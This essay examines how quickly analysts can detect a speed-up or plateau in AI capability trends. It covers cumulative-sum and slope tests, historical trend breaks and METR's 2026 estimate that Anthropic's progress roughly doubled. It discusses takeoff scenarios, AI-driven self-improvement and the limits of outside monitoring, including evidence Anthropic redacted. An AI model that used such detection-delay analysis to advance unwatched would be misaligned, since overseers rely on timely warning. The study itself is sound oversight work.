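The conclusions also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November.

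### Adding up small deviations

Once the figures are available, the analyst has to decide when they have departed from the old trend. The simplest method is to signal a change when a single new score is far enough from that trend. Factories have long used this rule, called a Shewhart chart, to monitor quality. It works well for large, sudden changes, but it tests each score separately, so it can miss a run of scores that are each slightly too high.

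The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from the old trend:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + deviation − allowance)

The analyst subtracts a small allowance each time, so the sum tends to fall while the old trend holds. The sum can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would hide a later change. The analyst signals a change when the sum reaches a chosen limit.

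Suppose a frontier model comes out every month and scores typically miss the trend line by 2 ECI points. Progress then speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year, so the gap between the scores and the old trend line grows by about 1.2 points each month. With an allowance of 1 point and no noise, the sum grows as follows.

| Months after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above the old trend | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
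| Points minus the allowance | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Running sum | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 12.5 |

A limit of 4 points gives an alarm in the third month, and a limit of 8 gives one in the fifth. But the lower limit also gives more false alarms. If the noise is random and normally distributed, a test for accelerations gives a false alarm about once every three years with a limit of 4, and about once every 28 years with a limit of 8.

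*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, shows the same trade-off with simulated data. The average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With one alarm limit, Page's test detects the rise 60 observations later. With half that limit, it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

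The mathematician Gary Lorden asked how good this trade-off could possibly be. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, his 1971 paper on the subject became his most cited. Lorden measured the average delay under the least favourable history before the change, and required the average time between false alarms to reach a set length. He proved that as false alarms become very rare, Page's test comes as close as possible to the shortest delay that any test can achieve. Other researchers later showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. For rare false alarms, the delay is roughly

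observations needed = ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / D

Here D measures the evidence each observation supplies after the change. For normally distributed scores that shift by m standard deviations, D is m²/2. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 9 observations to detect if one false alarm per 100 observations is acceptable. Cutting false alarms to one per 1,000 raises that to only about 14. A shift half as large takes four times as many observations to detect at the same false-alarm rate.

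The theory assumes that the analyst knows how the data behave before and after the change. AI progress is harder to monitor because a new slope makes the deviations grow over time, and nobody knows the new slope in advance. Even a small mistake about the old slope eventually adds up. If the true slope is 1.5 points a year higher than the analyst thinks, the mistake alone pushes the sum past 8 points in about 19 months. Refitting the old trend regularly would prevent this but could also absorb a slow acceleration into the trend.

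Statisticians have developed tests for this situation, which compare the slope in new data with the slope in an earlier training period. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) points out that many of these tests combine all the data since monitoring began, so data from before a change dilutes the evidence of it. If an analyst watches the ECI for a year before the trend steepens, two thirds of the monitoring data will still predate the change six months after it happens. Newer versions of the tests reduce this dilution.

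### How long it takes to measure a new slope

A cumulative sum shows when scores have left the old trend, but a one-time jump can also trigger its alarm. For example, a jump of 4 points adds 3 points a month to the sum, which passes the alarm threshold of 8 points in the third month. To tell a jump from lasting acceleration, the analyst has to estimate the slope after the break without assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended.

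With n releases spaced Δ years apart and a typical scatter of σ points, the standard error of that slope is about

σ√12 / (Δ × n^1.5)

The power is 1.5 because extra releases both average out the noise and lengthen the period over which the slope is measured. Doubling the number of releases at the same spacing reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.8.

With σ at 2 points and monthly releases, the standard error after six months is 5.7 points a year. A rise from 15 to 29 points a year is therefore about 2.5 standard errors (14/5.7). An analyst who flags a change at two standard errors would detect a rise of this size about 70 per cent of the time. After three months, the standard error is 16 points a year, which is larger than the rise itself.

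This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the break. Uncertainty about the old slope adds little, because the 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to June 2026 determine it to within about 0.7 points a year. Uncertainty about the date matters more. If the threshold rises from two to three standard errors, as a rough allowance for searching over many possible dates, a change must be 3.5 standard errors from the old slope to have the same chance of detection.

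| Change in the yearly gain | Monthly releases, known date | Quarterly releases, known date | Monthly releases, unknown date | Quarterly releases, unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 29 points | 6 months | 9 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 15 to 7.5 points | 9 months | 13 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 15 to 0 points | 6 months | 8 months | 7 months | 10 months |

*Approximate statistical delay, with a scatter of 2 points. With quarterly releases, the actual alarm would come at the next release.*

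A halving of the rate of progress takes longer to detect than a doubling because it changes the slope by fewer points. After six months of monthly releases, a fall to 7.5 points a year is only 1.3 standard errors from the old slope, a difference that an analyst could easily dismiss as noise.

In this formula, releasing a third as many models lengthens the wait by only 44 per cent, because the releases are spread over a longer stretch of the trend. Halving the scatter helps as much as quadrupling the number of releases. Better benchmarks could therefore shorten the delay considerably, even if laboratories release no more models.

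The assumptions are reasonably close to the real data. Record-setting models in Epoch AI's series arrived every 53 days on average, and their scores differed from the trend line by about 1.2 points. Those two figures would give slightly shorter delays than those in the monthly columns. But the latest scores are less certain than the small scatter suggests (Claude Fable 5's 90 per cent interval, for example, runs from 159 to 166), so a scatter of 2 points is a sensible precaution.

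If progress stops, a chart of record-setting models gets no new points, and the analyst has to judge what the time since the last record means. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the longest gap between records was 104 days. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the index's record for 84 days, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 later set new records. Tracking the best model released in each month or quarter, whether or not it sets a record, is a better way to detect a plateau.

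### Epoch AI's artificial accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested detection on artificial data in which they knew when progress had sped up. In their example, the capability of simulated models rises steadily for several years and then rises faster from the start of 2027, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. Each simulated model is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores too close to 0 or 100 per cent to be informative.

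They then tried to recover the acceleration from the benchmark scores alone, by fitting two straight lines, joined at an unknown date, to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. They repeated this with twofold, fourfold and eightfold accelerations, at several noise levels, and with the acceleration affecting either all models or only a quarter of them.

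When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the fourfold increase that the formula above predicts. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

Detection takes two to three months in the simulation and six in the worked example, mainly because the simulation has far more data. Its example settings include 600 models over ten years, or five a month, with a scatter equivalent to about 1.2 ECI points. With these settings, the formula gives 2.6 months. Real record-setting models arrive about once every two months, so the simulation is a better guide to how soon a laboratory could detect a change using its own internal models than to how soon outsiders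 could using public ones.

The method also gave many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there is a 10 per cent chance that progress has sped up, and the method always detects a real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23 per cent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for closer investigation.

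Another reason to doubt the short detection times is that a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one, though it should be much easier to find. Noise probably helped push the estimated slope over the threshold in many runs, which would also explain the false alarms. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change.

The simulated change is also unusually easy to detect because it happens on a single day. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration may be gradual, which would require a different method. The simulation also leaves out the lag between research and release. Reasoning models sped up progress in September 2024, and Epoch AI published its detailed comparison of rival trends 19 months later, in April 2026.

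### Total delay and the speed of a takeoff

For outsiders, the total delay is roughly the statistical delay plus the lag of four to seven months. A laboratory doesn't have to wait for release, and it may see a change in small experiments before it trains a full model. The estimates below for a laboratory are based on a lag of zero to three months and five measurements a month, each with the same scatter of 2 points.

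| Change | Outsider | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff: pace suddenly doubles | 10–15 months | 4–7 months |
| Plateau: pace halves | 13–18 months | 5–10 months |
| Compute bottleneck, seen in prices and deliveries | Up to 2 months, often before capability slows | Almost at once |
| Bottleneck seen only in capability: progress stops | 10–14 months | 3–7 months |

*Months from the change in research conditions to a reliable signal, with monthly public releases. Longer training runs would add up to six months for outsiders.*

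Prices can show a shortage quickly, but they can't show that it will slow capability, since a laboratory may find ways to use its chips better. The other estimates for outsiders are optimistic because they assume a sudden change. In the worked example at the start, the takeoff raises scores only 2 points above the old trend in its first year and another 8 in its second. A cumulative-sum test with a limit of 8 points would respond in about the fifteenth month. With the lag, outsiders would get the signal 19 to 22 months into the takeoff, when algorithmic efficiency would already be growing tenfold a year.

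A fast takeoff could be too quick for even a laboratory's own tests to keep up. With Forethought's doubling times for r = 3, software would become 32 times better in 73 days, before outsiders had seen any model that benefited from the acceleration. At r = 0.7, where progress gradually slows, the same improvement would take about 300 days, still slightly less than the shortest delay for outsiders.

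But these speeds apply only after AI can do all of AI research. Before that, labour uplift would probably rise for months or years as AI took over one part of the work after another. Training time would also slow the feedback, as Burtsev's model shows. This gradual start would be hard to see in benchmark scores, but a laboratory could track it through its own experiments and research spending.

Outsiders could respond sooner if laboratories reported scores for their internal models. With five measurements a month and no wait for release, the delay after a sudden doubling would fall from 10–15 months to about seven or eight. Most of the remaining delay would be training time. Only measurements of the research itself, such as labour uplift and efficiency in small experiments, could avoid it.

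## Regime changes recognised late or wrongly

The delays calculated above assume that analysts have accurate data, know the old trend and watch the right indicator. Economists, engineers and climate scientists have often lacked at least one of these, and have taken years to recognise trend changes that look obvious on a chart today.

### The productivity slowdown of the 1970s

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour of work. In the United States it grew by close to 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 (Kahn and Rich, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, November 2006). The slowdown was very hard to see at the time because growth varies from one year to the next by about as much as the trend had fallen.

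*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that economists published as the data came in. In 1970, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend productivity growth at 2.8 per cent a year. It lowered this to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979, about six years after the slowdown began.

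During those years the government also overestimated potential output, the most the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Output had grown by 4.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 1969, and in 1970 officials expected potential output to grow by 4.3 per cent a year. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) shows from publications of the time that officials lowered this forecast in steps to 3 per cent by 1979. Output grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1970 to 1998.

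Small errors in a growth rate add up over time to a large error in the level. By 1975, official figures overstated the gap between actual and potential output by more than ten percentage points, so the economy seemed to have far more spare capacity than it did. Up to half of that error came from the figures for actual output, which statisticians later revised upwards. Most of the rest came from overestimating potential output, partly because officials assumed unemployment could safely fall to 4 per cent, whereas a later estimate puts the safe level at about 6 per cent.

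Orphanides then applied the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates that gives a higher rate when inflation is above target or output is above potential. Using the data available in the 1970s, the rule gives rates close to those the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, actually set, but using corrected data it gives much higher ones. Following a respectable rule with a wrong estimate of the trend would therefore have led to much the same policy, which many economists blame for that decade's high inflation.

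Edge and colleagues found that forecasters adjusted their estimates of the trend much as a simple rule would:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

After a lasting change in growth, this rule takes nearly six years to cover half the distance to the new trend and about nineteen years to cover 90 per cent of it. Estimates fell faster in the 1970s because growth in some years was far below even the new trend. A rule that reacts faster also responds more to temporary changes. Raising the coefficient from 0.115 to 0.219 halves these times, but with the figures available at the time, it would have cut the estimated trend from 1.5 per cent in 1995 to 0.8 per cent in 1997, just as productivity growth was picking up.

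### The productivity speed-up of the late 1990s

Productivity growth returned to about 3 per cent a year around 1996, but the first official figures for that year showed only 0.7 per cent.

| Published at the start of | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth in 1996 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Trend: Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
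| Trend: Congressional Budget Office | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Trend: survey of professional forecasters | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

*Data collected by Edge and colleagues.*

Forecasters who hardly changed their estimates before 1999 read the published data correctly, since it showed no acceleration until then. Part of the jump in their estimates in 2000 came from a change in how the government measured output. The change added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in 1987–1994 and 0.2 points in 1995–1998, so it raised estimates of the trend without strengthening the case that growth had recently sped up.

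History also made economists cautious. In *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Stephen Roach objected that believers in a "new economy" were claiming that productivity growth had risen from 1 per cent in the 1980s to 3 or 4 per cent in the late 1990s. In the 1960s, the five-year trend had risen only from 1.75 to 2.25 per cent. Roach was right that the boldest claims were too high, but later estimates still show that trend growth roughly doubled. In *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?*, his June 2000 testimony to the US Senate's budget committee, Gordon said that output was growing faster than anyone had thought feasible as recently as 1997, but he attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity to the business cycle. His estimate of the trend rose from 1.85 per cent in 1999 to 2.25 per cent in 2000 and 2.5 per cent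 in 2003.

Other data could have settled the question about a year earlier. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) estimated the probability that the economy was in a period of high growth. Their model combined three series that should share a trend in the long run (output, pay and consumer spending, each per hour of work). With data up to the end of 1999, the three series together made a switch to high growth fairly certain, while productivity figures alone could not establish it. In their 2006 article, they reran the model on the data available each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998 and was close to 1 in 1999, within two years of the switch. But they had designed the model after the speed-up was well known, and few forecasters in 1998 would have thought to use those three series.

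The standard statistical tests were of little use. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) counts tests for a break at an unknown date among the major innovations of the previous fifteen years, so economists in the 1970s had mostly worked without them. Edge and colleagues ran such a test on half a century of productivity data and got a p-value of about 10 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The test looks for a single break, so a slowdown and a later speed-up partly cancel out.

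Kahn and Rich's model later missed a slowdown. In mid-2005, sluggish pay led it to signal a possible return to low productivity growth. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the warning faded, and in November 2006 the two economists judged that the trend was still strong. Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does…* (2014) quotes the economist John Fernald, who later concluded that productivity growth had slowed before the 2008 recession and fallen back close to its 1973–1995 pace, so the 2005 warning may well have been correct.

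### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it performs each second. Intel doubled the clock speed of its Pentium 4 chips in two years, to 3.06 gigahertz (billion steps a second) in November 2002. Earlier that year, the company had spoken of reaching 10 gigahertz. But two and a half years later, its fastest chip ran at only 3.8 gigahertz, as the hardware website AnandTech pointed out.

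The semiconductor industry publishes a joint roadmap so chip makers and their suppliers can plan together. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) presents the 2001 edition, and *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007) contains the revised figures.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
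| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz |

*Clock speeds of the fastest processors.*

Even the 2007 edition of the roadmap was far too optimistic about clock speeds, since desktop processors in 2016 still ran at around 4 gigahertz. But the roadmap's figures were partly targets for suppliers, so it is unfair to treat them purely as failed forecasts. Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" as a tension within the roadmap.

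The engineers who wrote the roadmap knew of the problem. Kahng, who chaired its design group, explained in a presentation that half of past speed gains had come from doing fewer logic operations in each clock cycle, and that this method was nearly exhausted. He also listed power as a growing difficulty. But the targets in that presentation still rose 17-fold in fifteen years.

Heat turned out to be the bottleneck. As transistors shrank, they leaked more and more current even when switched off. Leakage wasted only a few watts in the first Pentium 4 chips, but by 2005 it made up 35 to 50 per cent of the 115 watts used by the fastest one. Plotting leakage against the heat that an affordable cooler could remove would have given a better warning than clock speeds did.

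Herb Sutter, writing in Dr. Dobb's, dated the flattening of clock speeds to around the start of 2003. Intel postponed its 4-gigahertz Pentium in August 2004 and, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004), had dropped it by October. The industry's joint roadmap did not cut its growth rate for clock speeds to about 8 per cent a year until 2007. Intel, which had the best data, therefore took nearly two years to recognise the change, and the roadmap did not reflect it for more than four.

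Intel then turned to chips with several processor cores. One of its researchers, Shekhar Borkar, estimated that two small cores could deliver 70 to 80 per cent more performance than one, while a single core with twice as many transistors would deliver only 40 per cent more. Computing power kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, but programs benefit from extra cores only if programmers can divide up the work.

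### The supposed pause in global warming

An unusually strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time. Surface temperatures then rose so slowly that journalists, politicians and some scientists began to talk about a pause. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the surface had warmed by 0.05°C a decade from 1998 to 2012, less than half the average of 0.12°C a decade since 1951.

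The panel's interval for the later period ran from −0.05 to 0.15°C a decade. That range included both zero warming and the old trend, so fifteen years of data could not distinguish a plateau from a continuation of that trend. The estimate also depended heavily on starting in 1998. For the fifteen years starting in 1996, the rate was 0.14°C a decade. Starting a chart of AI progress at an unusually strong model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can likewise make later progress look slower than the underlying trend.

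Revised data removed part of the slowdown in global warming. In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at the American weather and ocean agency corrected for the growing use of buoys, which record slightly cooler water than ships do. Their estimate of warming for 1998–2012 rose from about 0.04 to 0.09°C a decade. In the same year, the statistician Niamh Cahill and two colleagues searched the whole temperature record for changes in slope. They found three, around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none since.

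Ocean heat content would have been a better indicator. The oceans absorb more than 90 per cent of the extra heat, and they kept warming throughout the supposed pause. Some climate scientists still think surface warming slowed for a while because of natural variation in the Pacific. That is compatible with Cahill's result, because temperatures can dip below a trend for a while without the trend changing.

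### The scaling wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that AI companies were gaining less from larger models. According to The Information, OpenAI employees who tested the company's next large model, Orion, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some doubted that it was reliably better at programming. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall.

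Later results supported what the employees had seen. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored about five points lower on the ECI than the company's reasoning model o1. But it scored roughly 16 points higher than GPT-4, which came out just under two years earlier. That is about 8 points a year, close to the frontier's pace before 2024. Pretraining was apparently still producing progress at about the old rate, though at a much higher cost, and insiders had hoped for more.

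A faster method had already appeared in o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, two months before the reports. It solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest for school students, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published charts in which accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The Information and Reuters described reasoning models as the companies' way around the problem, but others left this out when they repeated the story.

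Doubt was still reasonable in November 2024. OpenAI had shown results for only one family of reasoning models, mostly on mathematics, science and programming, and nobody knew whether the method would work elsewhere. METR wrote in March 2025 that time horizons might have started growing faster in 2024. Epoch AI did not publish its full comparison of rival curves until April 2026. Observers could have avoided the mistake by plotting reasoning models separately, but in late 2024 they would have had only one or two points to plot.

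### Forecasts of the pace in 2026

Some forecasters underestimated the pace again in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. In November, METR's investigation estimated that Anthropic's pace was roughly twice its earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but this isn't certain because the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, although six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

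The formulas in the discussion of labour uplift give a result close to Greenblatt's range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited his private estimate that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7. With his labour weight of 0.55, efficiency gains then arrive about 1.34 times as fast. Because larger training runs account for more than half of the growth in effective compute, the pace multiplier is only about 1.15. Doubling the pace through AI's help alone would require AI to multiply research labour by nearly nine. If the pace did double, then AI helped far more than Greenblatt thought, other causes contributed, or the formulas underestimate the effect of extra labour.

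In its August 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed that the ECI stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. This was a good assumption for public models, as it nearly matches their trend up to Claude Fable 5.2. The forecasters thought that AI had begun to contribute to this growth, and they mentioned a rumour that better pretraining might push 2026 above the trend. But some of their data, including the compute series, was last updated in December 2025.

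Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, a multiplier of 2, and that the gain (the multiplier minus one) doubled every five months. He expected programming to be effectively automated at a multiplier of 20. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting automation in the spring of 2028.

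The group also graded *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published in April 2025, in which AI makes a leading company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026. In August it judged that real events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. Three months later, drawing on METR's findings, Mowshowitz judged that they were several months ahead of the scenario. METR had examined research inside one company, whereas the AI Futures Project had averaged many indicators, from revenue to public interest in AI.

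The early-2026 essay that predicted the boost from reinforcement learning would fade has also underestimated progress so far. Three forecasts are too few to prove a general bias, especially since two of them use different measures of progress.

### Causes that recur

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers seldom study experts who judge a trend correctly. They show how such judgements fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

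Revisions to the data can be as large as the change that analysts are looking for. Revisions raised the figure for 1996 productivity growth by two points over three years, while the trend itself had risen by about one and a half. Revisions to the ECI are smaller relative to its growth. The three-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, equals about two and a half months of progress. A revision of that size is too small to hide a lasting acceleration, but it can create or erase the appearance of one in the first few months. Analysts should therefore save every published version of an index, as Edge and colleagues did with productivity data, to test whether their method would have worked with the figures available at the time.

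Trust in an old trend is harder to correct because it is usually justified. American productivity growth followed one trend for 25 years before 1973 and another for more than 20 years afterwards, so forecasters were right to react slowly to one or two odd years. The present AI trend dates only from September 2024, so a forecaster who gives it the same weight will be too slow to notice the next change. In the warming case, people made the opposite mistake and abandoned a well-supported trend after an outlier.

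When one method replaces another, an indicator tied to the old method can level off while overall progress continues or speeds up. This happened when Intel moved from faster clocks to more cores, and when AI companies moved from larger pretraining runs to reasoning. A report that a method has stopped working is evidence of a plateau only if nothing is replacing that method. Engineers usually know about the replacement early, because they are already building it.

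Checking a second data series is often the best protection against recognising a regime change late or wrongly. The productivity speed-up would have been visible sooner in pay and spending, and the limit on clock speeds would have been foreseeable from current leakage in chips. Ocean heat measurements contradicted the apparent pause in warming. But extra series help less when they share a source of error. Kahn and Rich note that a faulty measure of inflation would distort output, pay and spending together, because economists adjust all three for rising prices. Similarly, training on checkable tasks can inflate both the ECI and METR's time horizons, but it is less likely to distort power use, chip rental prices or the results of small experiments.

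## Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026: evidence of acceleration and its disputed cause

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI writes most of the code at both companies, so either one of the findings is wrong or the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to the pace of progress. METR's assessment is the most complete real-world test so far of the methods described above, because its staff could compare benchmark trends with private data on compute, efficiency and labour uplift.

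### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to the news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic also provided figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. The company could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

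METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also meant to examine how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, when METR had not yet reached a conclusion about it.

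Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders usually lack these early, direct indicators, so readers of the public version mainly have benchmark scores, interviews and METR's judgement. METR notes that much of even the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

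### What "twice as fast" rests on

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI (AECI). METR included unreleased models and dated them from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. At the old pace, the latest year's gain would have taken nearly two years.

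| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8× |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2× |

*Each figure compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.*

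The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the design of the index. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Recent models differ mainly on the hardest tasks, so a scale that spaces those tasks further apart gives recent models larger gains. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of the range, the trend has hardly changed, so the benchmark scores alone cannot establish that Anthropic sped up.

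METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later gain, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The baseline may also be too low, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, 29 points is a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

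Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It also limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, a restriction that is easy to overlook. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by reporting that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

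In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at a factor of just under two. In a companion review, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up publicly as roughly two than as less than two.

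### The guess that AI caused 80 per cent

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up as of October 2026, but it thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The code figures discussed earlier support this distinction. In late 2025, Anthropic's engineers merged about 2.5 times as much code as in 2024. Under Kwa's square-root rule, that is a labour uplift of about 1.6. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, this uplift would raise the overall pace by about 13 per cent, and only after the resulting methods had gone through a training run. AI was therefore not helping enough in October 2025 to have nearly doubled the slope.

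If AI contributed little at the start of the period and most of the extra progress by the end, other causes must have faded almost as fast as AI's contribution grew to keep the index rising in a straight line, which would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the slope rose during the year and METR had too few models to see it, or that AI's share is smaller than METR guesses.

The cause of the acceleration remains unclear from the interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average respondent reported working about 12 times faster with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the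 acceleration came from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is weaker than a forecast of acceleration, because progress can fail to speed up even without an obvious bottleneck, for example if ideas get harder to find. METR published no forecasts for future models.

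### Google DeepMind's steady slope

Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

That leaves about 12 per cent that needed no such help. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 26 per cent of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August, because Google's figure covers changes to code, while Anthropic's covers many kinds of research task and includes tasks that Claude led but a person supervised and approved.

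Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more organisational investment. This explanation is plausible because, by the ECI conversion used earlier, a model with twice the effective compute expected for its date would score about 4.5 points above the trend. If extra compute was the main reason, later models should drift back towards the old trend unless Google keeps increasing its compute faster than before.

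Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, because AI's help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October figures are better evidence of the pace, because a remark about causes doesn't show how fast progress is.

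Google's steady slope counts against the idea that progress speeds up wherever AI writes most of the code. It doesn't rule out an AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, which may have better agents or use them more. But an explanation of Anthropic's break in trend should also account for why Google had none.

### Researchers working ten times faster

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's conclusions to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report. Since training compute did not grow faster, better methods must account for the acceleration. She calculates that AI would have had to multiply research labour by a factor of four to nine to double the pace at first. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift must keep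 growing to sustain the new pace. Her central guess for today's uplift is a factor of about ten, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

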